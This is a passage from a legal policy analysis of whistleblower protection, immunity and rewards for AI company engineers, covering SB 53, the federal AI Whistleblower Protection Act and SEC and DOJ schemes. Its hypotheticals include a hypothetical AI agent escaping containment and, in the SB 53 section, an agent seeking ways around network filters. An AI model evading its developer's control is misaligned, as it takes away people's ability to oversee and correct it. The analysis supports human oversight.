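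The biggest difference is that the employee in the Hamburg game knew for certain whether the employer had broken the rule, while an engineer who reports that a model behaves differently when it detects a test may be unsure whether the pattern is real. Generous protection in AI might therefore attract fewer liars and more honest people who are wrong, and the laboratory figures on false reports provide almost no information about honest mistakes. Many such mistakes would still use up a regulator's time, but they would call for faster technical checks, because a penalty for lying does not deter someone who believes the report.

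Success is also easier to measure in fraud cases. Dey and colleagues could check whether the Justice Department joined a lawsuit and whether the lawsuit settled. If a safety report leads a company to fix a filter and no harm follows, nobody can be sure that the fix prevented any. An authority could then mistake a valuable report for a false alarm and become less willing to act on the next one, much as the prosecutors in the experiment lost interest.

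Rewards under the False Claims Act come out of what the government recovers, but a flaw in a containment system may involve no stolen money to recover. An engineer can also have far more at risk than a typical reward would replace. The equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk when he left OpenAI was worth about 14 times the average expected reward in the fraud study.

Findings about cartels apply least well to ordinary engineering faults. Leniency works by making partners in a secret agreement afraid that one of them will report the others. Teams whose separate decisions combined to let an AI agent escape had no agreement to betray and may have committed no offence that leniency could forgive. A situation in which several people know their company has published false test results, and all have kept quiet, is much more like a cartel. Each can expose the others, so offering leniency to the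 first person to report could persuade someone to come forward, as it does in a cartel.

Before a company settles its policy, it could survey its own engineers. It could randomly assign them to read a draft with a participation exclusion or one without, then ask whether they would report an imagined containment failure that they had partly caused. An outside body could collect the answers anonymously and compare how many in each group would report. The answers would be hypothetical, like those in Feldman and Lobel's surveys, but they would come from the people the policy is meant to protect.

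## Immunity and rewards for people who took part

When a court makes a company pay Engineer C's lost wages, it reverses a wrong the company did to C. Immunity and rewards go further. If prosecutors agree not to charge C over the falsified containment results, the public gives up a case it could have brought. If a regulator pays C for the report, C may end up better off than a colleague who tested the containment honestly. C also needs to know before reporting whether the law protects the job, whereas the authorities usually decide about charges and payments after an investigation, when they know what C did. A drafter therefore has good reason to protect jobs broadly but limit immunity and rewards according to the reporter's role in the wrongdoing.

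Immunity for making a report should be as broad as job protection, because everyone who reports honestly needs it, including Engineer A, who did nothing wrong. Only people like Engineers B and C also need immunity for what they did before reporting.

### Liability for making the report

When Engineer A sends the containment logs to a regulator, A may break a confidentiality agreement, disclose a trade secret and copy files that belong to the company. The company could sue over any of these even if the law stopped it from firing A.

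The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a pending federal bill, would prevent an employer from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected report. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that this does not help employees who never report because they believe the agreement binds them. They recommend copying the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which makes it unlawful to impede communication with the Commission, whether or not the attempt silences anyone. Under their proposed wording, a company would break the law merely by imposing an agreement that staff could reasonably read as forbidding a protected report.

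The U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions* (2018) already gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". According to a PolicyRisk summary, someone suing an employer for retaliation can also use the secret in court if they file it under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality contracts, and an employer that fails to do so cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee.

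This immunity has gaps that matter for AI. It applies only to reports of suspected violations of law, so it may not protect A for warning an agency about a dangerous containment failure that breaks no law. It covers disclosures to officials and lawyers, but not to an outside evaluator or a journalist. It also removes liability only under trade-secret law, so the company might still sue A for breach of contract.

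The word "solely" could cause trouble for Engineer D, who has a grudge and a rival job offer. If D gives the secret only to the agency, the natural reading is that D disclosed it for the purpose of reporting, whatever D felt about the company. But a company's lawyers could argue that someone who also wanted revenge or a reward had a further purpose. That reading would be strange, because it would deny immunity to people who respond to rewards that Congress itself offers. A new statute can avoid the argument by protecting disclosures made "in the course of reporting".

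Under Article 21 of the European Union's directive, reporters are also not liable for acquiring or accessing the information they report, unless doing so was a crime in its own right. The preamble extends the immunity to someone who copies documents in breach of contract or reads a colleague's emails, but leaves hacking and trespass to national criminal law.

So A could copy logs from A's own work, and could probably open a colleague's folder of test results if A's account had access to it. Using a stolen password to open the same folder would probably be a crime. The immunity also covers only information that the person later reports. If A copies 10,000 files and sends the regulator 12, the company could still sue over the others. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by letting engineers describe the relevant files, then ordering the company to preserve and hand them over.

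### Liability for what the reporter did earlier

Immunity for reporting does not protect C from liability for the falsification itself. The SEC's rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *No amnesty*, allows the Commission to take action against whistleblowers for their own violations, although it will take their cooperation into account. The agency that receives a report can therefore penalize the whistleblower, even one who is protected from retaliation.

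Australia's Corporations Act protects people from liability for making a qualifying disclosure, but not for their own misconduct that the disclosure reveals. However, if they made the disclosure to certain authorities, including the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, prosecutors generally cannot use the information against them in criminal or penalty proceedings, unless the case is about whether the information is false.

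This protection is of limited use to a software engineer whose actions are logged. Suppose C tells the commission, "I changed the failed results to passes." Prosecutors could not use the statement, but they could use a company log that recorded the change under C's name. The protection is more useful to someone who took part in an unrecorded conversation, because the confession may be the only evidence of it.

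Prosecutors sometimes promise more when they need a participant's evidence. Under the Justice Department's *Leniency Policy* (2022), a person who reports their part in an antitrust crime such as price-fixing receives leniency if they cooperate fully and the Antitrust Division doesn't already have information about the crime from another source. They also must not have coerced anyone into taking part, and they must clearly not have been the leader or originator. If someone doesn't meet these conditions, the division still considers giving them immunity or a non-prosecution agreement, which is a promise not to charge them, but it doesn't guarantee either.

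This exclusion is broader than Congress's planner-and-initiator rule for job protection in the same field. Suppose an executive proposes a cartel at a trade dinner and leaves others to work out the prices. The executive originated the agreement but arguably did not plan it, so they could lose the guarantee of leniency but keep protection from retaliation. According to the National Law Review, the department's antitrust reward scheme uses the same test as the leniency policy, so this executive could not claim a reward either.

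### The programme for individuals who disclose their own crimes

The Justice Department offered similar terms for other corporate crimes in *The Criminal Division's Pilot Program on Voluntary Self-Disclosures for Individuals* (2024). A participant can obtain a non-prosecution agreement by meeting these conditions:

- The information is new to the department, and the person reports it before any government investigation or request.
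- The person discloses everything they know, including the full extent of their own role.
- They can provide substantial help against people or companies that are at least as culpable.
- They give up any profit from the crime and compensate the victims.

The programme excludes chief executives, chief financial officers, whoever organised or led the scheme, and anyone previously convicted of fraud or dishonesty. Nicole Argentieri, who then headed the division, explained the programme's purpose in the blog post *Criminal Division's Voluntary Self-Disclosures Pilot Program for Individuals*. She wrote that participants often have the best evidence of corporate crime, and that rewarding whoever reports first puts pressure on everyone else, including the company.

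It is unclear whether prosecutors still offer these agreements. The programme's page for applicants, the Justice Department's *Criminal Division Pilot Program On Voluntary Self-Disclosures For Individuals* (2024), was still online in January 2026. In March the department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement* page listed the division's rewards for whistleblowers but not this programme. That month the department also introduced a single policy for companies, which does not change antitrust leniency, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*. Even in 2024, the memorandum that set up the programme stated that it gave nobody an enforceable right.

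Local federal prosecutors have their own versions. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois' *Individual Self-Disclosure Program* (2026), in effect since May, offers immunity, an agreement to defer or drop prosecution, or a lighter sentence. Prosecutors treat leading a scheme as one of twelve factors, not as an automatic exclusion. They do not accept anonymous reports, but a lawyer can describe the case and the client's role before naming the client. The law firm Sidley's note *Three Potential Benefits, One Powerful Incentive* lists ten other districts with programmes for individuals, including Northern California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters.

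If the false containment results helped the company deceive a federal agency that was paying for the system, the fraud would fall within the 2024 programme. Engineer B, who signed the incomplete test on a manager's instruction, can give evidence against someone at least as culpable, but C, who acted alone, probably cannot. The Illinois programme also favours information that leads to the prosecution of others. But if executives discovered the falsification and used the results anyway, C could testify against them.

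How these programmes treat a participant therefore depends both on how blameworthy the participant is and on whether they can help convict somebody else. The second factor makes sense for prosecutors, but a safety regulator may want to hear about the hole in the containment even if nobody else is guilty. An agreement with prosecutors would also not stop people harmed by the failure from suing C.

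### What reward schemes pay participants

American reward schemes may reduce or refuse payment to people who planned the wrongdoing they report, and may refuse it to people convicted for their part in it.

The False Claims Act lets the court reduce a whistleblower's share of the recovery if they "planned and initiated" the fraud (31 U.S.C. § 3730(d)(3)). A whistleblower convicted of a crime arising from their role in the fraud must leave the lawsuit and receives nothing, but the government can continue the case.

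The tax scheme, in section 7623(b) of title 26, normally pays 15% to 30% of what the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects because of a whistleblower's information. The IRS may reduce the award if the whistleblower planned and initiated the actions that led to the unpaid tax. It must deny the award if that person was convicted of a crime arising from *that planning role*. In Bradley Birkenfeld's case, this wording could decide whether he received $104 million or nothing.

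### Bradley Birkenfeld

Birkenfeld, an American, worked for the Swiss bank UBS in Geneva from 2001 to 2005, in a business that helped wealthy Americans hide money from the tax authorities. In 2007 he took information about it to the Justice Department and asked for immunity, which the department refused. He also spoke to the IRS, the SEC and a Senate subcommittee.

Prosecutors said Birkenfeld had not been open about his dealings with Igor Olenicoff, a Californian property developer he had helped evade tax. In June 2008 Birkenfeld pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States. In February 2009 UBS agreed to pay $780 million and give the American government the names of some of its clients. In August 2009 a judge sentenced Birkenfeld to 40 months in prison, although the prosecutor had told the court the government would probably not have discovered the scheme without him.

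He left prison in August 2012. The next month, his lawyers announced that the IRS had awarded him $104 million.

Birkenfeld could still receive the award because his conviction was for taking part in the conspiracy, and the tax statute denies payment only when a conviction arises from having planned and initiated the scheme. Birkenfeld did not start UBS's business with American clients, and the IRS paid him, so it evidently concluded that the bar did not apply. Under the wording of the False Claims Act, a conviction arising from any role would have denied him a share.

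His case does not support either approach well. The award is hard to defend to a banker who refused to help clients cheat and received nothing. But a strict rule against paying anyone convicted would have let prosecutors decide, by charging him, whether the most valuable informant in the case could be paid. It would have been better for him to disclose his own part fully, then settle an agreement about prosecution before handing over everything else. The Criminal Division's 2024 programme was an attempt to offer that, although its prosecutors could not include tax offences without approval from the officials responsible for them.

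### How the SEC calculates a participant's award

The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money collected in a successful case if the sanctions exceed $1 million. Under the SEC regulation *Awards to whistleblowers who engage in culpable conduct*, sanctions that the whistleblower must pay don't count toward that threshold. Neither does a penalty on a company or other entity if it is based substantially on conduct that the whistleblower "directed, planned, or initiated."

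Suppose a case produces $1.5 million in sanctions. The reporter must pay $200,000, and a subsidiary must pay $500,000 for a fraud the reporter directed, so $700,000 of the total is based on the reporter's own conduct. The parent company must pay the remaining $800,000 for separate misconduct.

| Sanctions | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total | $1,500,000 |
| Ordered against the reporter | −$200,000 |
| Ordered against the subsidiary | −$500,000 |
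| Counted toward the threshold | $800,000 |

Since $800,000 is below the threshold, the reporter receives nothing. Without the exclusion, the award would have been between $150,000 and $450,000, assuming the SEC collected everything.

The sanctions can be divided this way only because different parties owe them. If the SEC had ordered one company to pay the whole $1.5 million, it would exclude either all of it or none of it, depending on whether the reporter's conduct was a substantial basis for the company's liability. The parallel rule for commodities markets, in CustomsMobile's *Awards to whistleblowers who engage in culpable conduct*, is more generous. It excludes the sanction only if liability rests "primarily" on conduct that the reporter "principally" directed, planned or initiated. Someone responsible for a little under half of the wrong would have a better chance under that rule.

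Planners can still receive an award under the SEC's rule. If total sanctions were $2.5 million and the excluded amount stayed at $700,000, the remaining $1.8 million would pass the threshold and the planner could receive $180,000 to $540,000. But under the eCFR's *Eligibility and forms*, anyone convicted of a crime related to the case is ineligible, so a minor participant with a conviction can get less than an unconvicted planner.

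Participants who remain eligible may receive a smaller percentage. The eCFR's *Criteria for determining amount of award* lists the factors the Commission may consider, including the person's role and seniority and whether they knew they were doing wrong, profited, or delayed unreasonably before reporting. Helping to repair the harm can increase the award. The list is exhaustive and does not include the person's motive for reporting, so even a scheme with detailed rules about role can leave motive out.

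### What Engineers B and C would receive

Suppose the company told investors that its containment had passed every test, and the SEC makes it pay $10 million for misleading them. In each case below, the engineer is the only whistleblower and has no criminal conviction.

Engineer A could expect $3 million. When the maximum award is $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the maximum to a whistleblower who was not culpable, did not delay unreasonably and did not interfere with the company's compliance system.

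If the SEC judged the incomplete test culpable, B would lose that presumption but still receive between $1 million and $3 million. The company's sanction would count in full because B did not plan the deception. B's training and position would matter, as would whether B knew the company would show the result to investors.

C would probably receive nothing, because the company's liability would rest substantially on results that C falsified. If the company would have misled investors in the same way without those results, C could argue that the exclusion does not apply. Even then, the Commission could reduce the award for C's culpability.

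B might do worse under the Justice Department's reward scheme for corporate crime. The department's *Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* (2024) allows awards of up to 30% of the first $100 million forfeited, after costs and compensation for victims, but none to anyone who "meaningfully participated" in the crime. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 2)* (2025) explains that people with a minimal role can still qualify if they were plainly among the least culpable. B would have to argue that signing the test was a minimal role. If that argument failed, B could not receive an award but could seek a non-prosecution agreement, if prosecutors still offer them.

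This division makes sense for deliberate crimes, since participants often value freedom from prosecution more than money. It works less well for AI failures, because B may not have committed a crime and so would not need an agreement with prosecutors. B would take on the career risk of reporting and might receive neither immunity nor a reward.

### Proposals to pay AI whistleblowers

AI employees can already seek an SEC award if they report a securities violation, but many safety problems will not involve one. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give employees who win a retaliation claim double back pay, and Gitau and colleagues recommend that back pay explicitly include equity. According to self-reported figures they cite, median total pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If the remedy covered only salary, an engineer could lose roughly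 $245,000 to $317,000 a year.

Gitau and colleagues also raise the possibility of accelerated vesting, which would immediately give a claimant shares they would otherwise have earned over several more years. They compare this incentive to the SEC's rewards. The two are only partly alike, because the engineer would receive the shares as a remedy for retaliation, and one whose employer fixed the problem and treated them well would gain nothing extra. Accelerated vesting would therefore work mostly as insurance, which makes it a safer way to help people who built the system. To profit from a fault they had planted, they would have to provoke an unlawful dismissal and then win in court. One weakness is that the report itself might make the shares worth less.

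Double back pay includes a reward, since half of it goes beyond what the person lost. If the person knowingly created the danger, a statute could send that half to a public fund. C would then receive only the lost wages, but the company would still pay double, so retaliation would cost it just as much.

A true reward for AI safety reports would pay for useful information even if nobody retaliated against the person who reported it. The best argument for making people who built the system eligible is the same as for job protection: excluding them would shut out the best-informed witnesses. They may also have to give up a highly paid career to report.

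The case against rewarding people who took part is strongest when an engineer can influence how serious the problem becomes. Most existing schemes pay a percentage of the sanctions or money recovered, so a larger case brings a larger award. Suppose an engineer finds a fault in January, when it would lead to a $2 million penalty, but expects the penalty to reach $10 million by December. Reporting at once would bring at most $600,000, since the SEC's maximum award is 30%. Waiting would bring $1 million even if the SEC cut the award to its 10% minimum because of the delay.

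If an AI agent can escape its containment, the harm to the public from those months of waiting could far exceed the value of the reward. An AI scheme could instead start with a fixed sum and reduce it for each month of unexplained silence, not counting time the engineer spent trying to get the company to fix the fault. It could pay A in full, pay B a reduced amount, and pay nothing to anyone who knowingly created the danger without being told or pressured to. C would then have no financial reason to falsify a test and report it later, but would keep the same protection from retaliation as everyone else.

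## How AI laws, bills and company policies treat role and motive

Most whistleblower rules written for AI companies are only a year or two old, and they protect jobs but don't offer rewards. California's statute and the main federal bill don't test motive or exclude people who helped cause the problem, so Engineer D's grudge and Engineer C's falsified results matter less than they might have under older laws. Whether an engineer is protected often depends on the position they hold and how serious a danger they think they have found.

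### Protection by job description

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers or violations to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. It also bans company rules and contracts that prevent such reports, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack.

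The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared the statute with the federal bill, finds it unclear which employees qualify. He quotes a critic who says it excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and staff whose work does not directly address the risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

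All four engineers in the containment case probably qualify, because they all build or test a safeguard. That includes C, who faked the risk assessment, because assessing the risk was C's job. Suppose a fifth engineer, E, trained the agent to finish tasks despite obstacles. E notices in the training logs that the agent has started looking for ways around network filters, and warns a manager. E did nothing wrong and has information the containment team lacks, but SB 53 may not protect E at all, because E's job was to make the agent more capable and nobody made E responsible for safety incidents.

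Because the definition is based on a person's duties regardless of their conduct, it can protect someone who falsified a safety test and exclude an innocent colleague who built the model. A clean-hands rule would do almost the opposite. This result was probably unintended.

Excluding E adds little to the statute's existing safeguards against uninformed reports and the loss of trade secrets. The argument for limiting the law to safety staff is that they are better able to judge whether a danger is real, and that every extra person who may disclose confidential information adds some risk to trade secrets. But the statute already requires reasonable cause for the whistleblower's belief, which rules out most uninformed reports. It also protects reports only to officials and people inside the company, which limits who can learn a trade secret.

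Even A's protection is not certain. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company could argue that A's job was to keep test agents off the internet, not to prevent deaths. It could also cite A's job description, which the company wrote. The statute requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, and a developer that wants to avoid these disputes can send the notice to all its staff and treat them all as covered.

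### How large the danger must be

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk" or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency provisions.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from one of a few listed causes, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

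An agent that gets through the hole in the containment has evaded control, which is the right kind of behaviour for a report of danger. But if A thinks the worst plausible result is a theft of $200 million from a bank, the harm is far below the threshold and A's warning would not qualify. If A thinks the agent could shut down a hospital network and kill 60 people, the warning might qualify, even though the facts about the filter are the same. Engineers are usually much better at establishing that a filter fails than at predicting what an escaped agent would do next, but the law makes protection depend on that prediction. Gantt gives chatbots that encourage emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes as another example of what the threshold leaves out.

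The second route may be more useful. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the company's framework promises tested containment for its agents, the company may violate the statute by running them behind a filter it knows has failed. A can report that without estimating deaths.

### "Good faith" in the internal channel

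SB 53 also makes large frontier developers provide an internal process for anonymous reports, with a differently worded condition for using it. A covered employee may use the process if they believe in good faith that the information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation.

In this sentence, "good faith" describes the belief, so its natural meaning is an honest belief. Nothing suggests that the legislature wanted a developer to bar D from the channel because of a bad performance review. But the statute does not define the phrase, and the British experience with *Street* is a reason to define it.

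The two standards also leave a gap for an engineer who sincerely but unreasonably concludes from one ambiguous log entry that an agent has escaped. The engineer may use the anonymous channel, because the belief is honest. But if a manager works out who sent the report and fires the engineer, the ban on retaliation offers no protection, because it requires reasonable cause. People are likely to assume that a channel they are entitled to use is safe. A company can close the gap by promising not to punish anyone for an honest report through the channel, even if the belief behind it was unreasonable.

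### What protects a Californian engineer outside the definition

An engineer like E can still rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. It covers employees in any industry who disclose information to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, whether or not disclosure is part of their job. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a violation of a statute or regulation, so a warning about a danger that breaks no law does not qualify.

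SB 53 has made an older law, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, more useful to AI staff, because a developer that breaks its published safety framework now violates a state statute. An employee who reasonably believes that the company has ignored its framework can report that under section 1102.5, even if they are not a "covered employee" under SB 53. This works only for promises in the framework, and a developer can keep those vague.

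In *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012), a college administrator said her employer had punished her for objecting to practices she believed unlawful. California's Court of Appeal held that whether section 1102.5 covers a communication depends on the nature of the communication, not the whistleblower's motive. D would therefore keep protection under the general law. A court would probably read SB 53 the same way, since both laws use the phrase "reasonable cause to believe", although the 2012 decision does not bind it on a statute passed thirteen years later.

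### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and has no whistleblower section of its own. That matters less than it would in California, because New York's general law, section 740 of the Labor Law, already protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 doesn't limit protection to a list of safety jobs or set a threshold of 50 casualties. In New York, E would be protected for the warning about the agent, and so would A, even if the worst likely outcome were a few injuries.

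Under Section 740, an employee must normally make a "good faith" effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as an imminent danger or a reasonable fear that the employer will destroy evidence. This condition depends on whether the employee really tried to tell the company, regardless of why they wanted to tell anyone.

Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of illegality. Illinois is now another exception, because since January 2025 its Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report an activity that they believe in good faith either breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. "Good faith" describes the belief, as it does in SB 53's internal channel. Unlike most American whistleblower laws, the Illinois wording could protect an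 engineer whose belief was honest but unreasonable, unless courts decide that a good-faith belief must be reasonable.

Protection under these general laws does not depend on who caused the danger. These laws are a better model for AI than SB 53, and legislators in both states wrote them without AI in mind.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as almost any business that pays people for work, so it would apply to a hospital that uses AI as well as the company that trained the model. The bill's definitions of workers and employers don't mention what the person worked on, and A, B, C, D and E would all be covered.

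The bill forbids retaliation for "any lawful act" done in providing information about an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation. A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire the most advanced AI technology. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill protects reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act, but not reports to the press.

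The bill protects information about an actual violation or about conduct that the person reasonably believes to be one, so, read literally, it requires no particular belief from someone who reports a real violation. If D passed on a rumour about the containment that D privately doubted, and the rumour turned out to be true, the protection for actual violations would cover D. A court might well find that reasonable belief is implied in both cases. Hardly anyone will report something without knowing whether it is true and rely on being right, so the literal reading would mainly help people whose evidence was thin but whose warning proved correct.

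There is no motive test. The phrase "bad faith" appears once, in the rules on going to court, and concerns how an employee conducts the case, not why they made the report. An employee must first complain to the Department of Labor, and can take the case to a federal court if the department has not decided it within 180 days, unless the employee's own bad faith caused the delay.

For complaints to the department, the bill adopts the procedure and burdens of proof in the aviation whistleblower law, 49 U.S.C. 42121(b). It does not adopt subsection (d), which contains the aviation law's exclusion for deliberate violations. An employer could hardly argue that the exclusion applies too, because the bill cites subsection (b) specifically. C would therefore keep protection for the report, and the company would have to show that it dismissed C for the falsification.

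The procedure borrowed from the aviation law also gives an employee 90 days to complain to the department. The bill's six-year deadline, which The Legal 500 and Gitau and colleagues both list, applies to lawsuits in federal court, and only someone who has already complained to the department can bring one. An engineer who spent four months negotiating with the company after a dismissal could lose the claim while believing there were years left. Congress should put a longer deadline for the first complaint in the bill.

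### Summaries that add good faith

Some descriptions of the bill add a good-faith requirement that it does not contain. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers need not prove a breach of the law, "only that they act in good faith" in flagging a possible one. Luskin probably means that whistleblowers are still protected if they make an honest mistake, which is right as long as the mistake was reasonable.

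The difference matters most to someone like D. An engineer with a rival job offer who reads that they must "act in good faith" may conclude that the offer disqualifies them. The summary also wrongly implies that the law protects people whose belief was honest but unreasonable. As with the British *Street* ruling, employees are much more likely to read a summary than the law itself. Companies that explain the law to staff should use the words "reasonably believes" and add that the reason for reporting does not matter.

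Congress could help by stating in S. 1792 that a whistleblower's motive is irrelevant. The bill doesn't mention motive, and neither did the federal law into which the court in *Fiorillo* read a motive test. A court today would have less reason to do the same, because it could look at the clause on motive that Congress added to the federal-employee statute in 2012. But a company's lawyer could use that clause to argue that Congress knew how to make motive irrelevant and chose not to in S. 1792. Copying the clause into the bill would settle the question.

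### What "lawful" does to an engineer with a confidentiality agreement

The word "lawful" describes the act of providing information, not the reporter's earlier conduct, so C's report can be lawful even though the falsification was not. A company might still argue that the word excludes reporters who took part in the wrongdoing, but the grammar doesn't support that reading.

A report that breaks a confidentiality agreement should probably still count as lawful under the bill. Almost every AI engineer has signed such an agreement, so if a breach made the report unlawful, an employer could cancel the protection by drafting a broad enough one. But the bill provides that no contract, policy or condition of employment can waive or alter the rights it gives. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by the office of Sen. Chuck Grassley, the bill's sponsor, also names restrictive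 severance and nondisclosure agreements as a problem the bill addresses.

How an engineer obtained the evidence is a separate question from the engineer's role or motive. Sending a regulator logs that the engineer uses every day looks lawful, but copying the model itself onto a personal drive to prove that theft is possible gives the company grounds to allege a crime or something close to one.

Protection is less clear when a warning discloses trade secrets. S. 1792 protects warnings of dangers that no law forbids, but the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets may not cover them. Suppose A sends an agency the design of the filter to explain why agents can get through it, and no law requires a working filter. The company could argue that A misused a trade secret, and that the bill does not protect the disclosure because it was unlawful. Nothing in the bill's text rules out this argument,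 although Congress is very unlikely to have meant to protect a vague warning but not a detailed one.

The simplest fix is to delete "lawful" and list what the bill does not protect, such as hacking or sending classified information to someone without clearance. If the word stays, the bill should state that giving confidential information to one of the listed recipients is lawful for the bill's purposes.

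### The first warning, and other gaps

The bill's treatment of danger has a more basic flaw. It protects a report of a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, but not a warning of the danger alone.

Suppose A discovers the hole on Monday and tells a manager that morning. The company did not know about the hole, so it has not failed to respond to it. If the hole breaks no federal law and gives nobody a way to acquire the technology, A's warning falls outside both definitions. The company could dismiss A that afternoon and argue that A had reported no AI violation. A court would be reluctant to accept this argument, but an engineer's first warning to a manager is the most ordinary kind of safety report, and its protection should not depend on a sympathetic court.

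Gitau and colleagues assessed the bill for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, and a partner think tank. They recommend removing the phrase. They argue that it makes the whistleblower establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that an employer could use any cosmetic response as a defence. The first worry is a little overstated, because an engineer needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The second is more serious, particularly for people who work on safety. The company might well respond to a hole in the containment by assigning A to fix it. It could then say that it responded appropriately and that any failure was A's own, so A's role would affect the case even though the definition doesn't mention it.

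Their other proposals also affect people according to their position or their part in the problem:

- **Refusals.** The bill protects people who report, but does not expressly protect someone who refuses an order they reasonably believe to be illegal. Adding this would help B at the moment it matters most, when the manager asks for a signature on the incomplete test. A law that protects B only after signing has waited for B to become a participant.
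- **Outside evaluators.** A researcher at an independent testing organisation may examine a model under a partnership that involves no payment from the developer. The researcher is then not the developer's employee or contractor. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.
- **State law.** A report that a developer broke SB 53 or the RAISE Act is not a report of a federal violation. They would add state laws on AI, and state regulators as recipients.
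- **Visas.** Many AI researchers can stay in the United States only while an employer sponsors them. The proposal would treat withdrawing that sponsorship as retaliation, and let the person keep working while the case continues.
- **The public.** They would protect disclosure to the public if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious, though never for classified information.

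They also want the law to presume, as a California law does, that an employer who punishes someone within 90 days of a report is retaliating, unless the employer shows otherwise. They want fines for retaliation of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $50 million per violation, and double back pay for one engineer would be a small fraction of that.

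None of the amendments addresses motive or the reporter's role in the harm. That is understandable, because the bill mentions neither and its supporters don't want to invite an exclusion. Leaving out the reporter's role works well enough, but an express clause on motive would be safer.

Luskin also proposes protecting reports that a company has ignored its own safety procedures. This would fill a gap, since many of the complaints AI employees have made concern rushed testing that broke no law. The change is safe in a bill without a participation exclusion. But if Congress later added one based on nuclear law, an engineer who had skipped a minor internal step might count as having caused a violation and lose protection. Anyone broadening the definition of what people may report should check that it doesn't also exclude more people from protection.

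### Where the bill stands

Senators from both parties introduced S. 1792 in May 2025. It went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions and has not become law. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment adds contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

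In late September, according to The Legal 500, Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that lawmakers were still negotiating the contents of the defence bill, mostly in connection with AI chip exports. If the protections do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. So in December 2026 an engineer at a private AI company has no federal whistleblower law written for AI and cannot rely on S. 1792 when deciding whether to report.

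### Two proposals from the House

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft would ban retaliation against employees and contractors for "lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. The remedies resemble those in S. 1792, including reinstatement and double back pay. The summary mentions no condition about motive or participation.

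But the draft protects reports of violations, and the summary does not extend this protection to reports of dangers. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. Trahan's office told Saxena that federal rules would replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, among others. If that includes SB 53's employment provisions, a safety engineer in California who warned of a catastrophic danger that broke no law could lose protection without a federal replacement. General laws would survive, so an engineer who gave the same warning in New York could still rely on section 740.

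Lawmakers then split the draft into separate bills. In July they introduced the one on the most capable models as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which does not ban retaliation. It would require the Commerce Department to set up a confidential channel for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. An engineer could use it as a member of the public, regardless of role or motive.

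The bill's channel for reporting incidents would be a poor substitute for job protection. The official in charge must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review one from the public. State attorneys general can ask to receive the reports too, so more people may see them than an engineer expects. The bill also distinguishes incidents from risks. An engineer could report that an agent had escaped, since any loss of control counts as an incident, but a security hole that no agent has used yet may not count as one. The separate channel for catastrophic risks is open only to large developers. An engineer who wants to warn the government before an escape would have to do it some other way, without protection under this bill.

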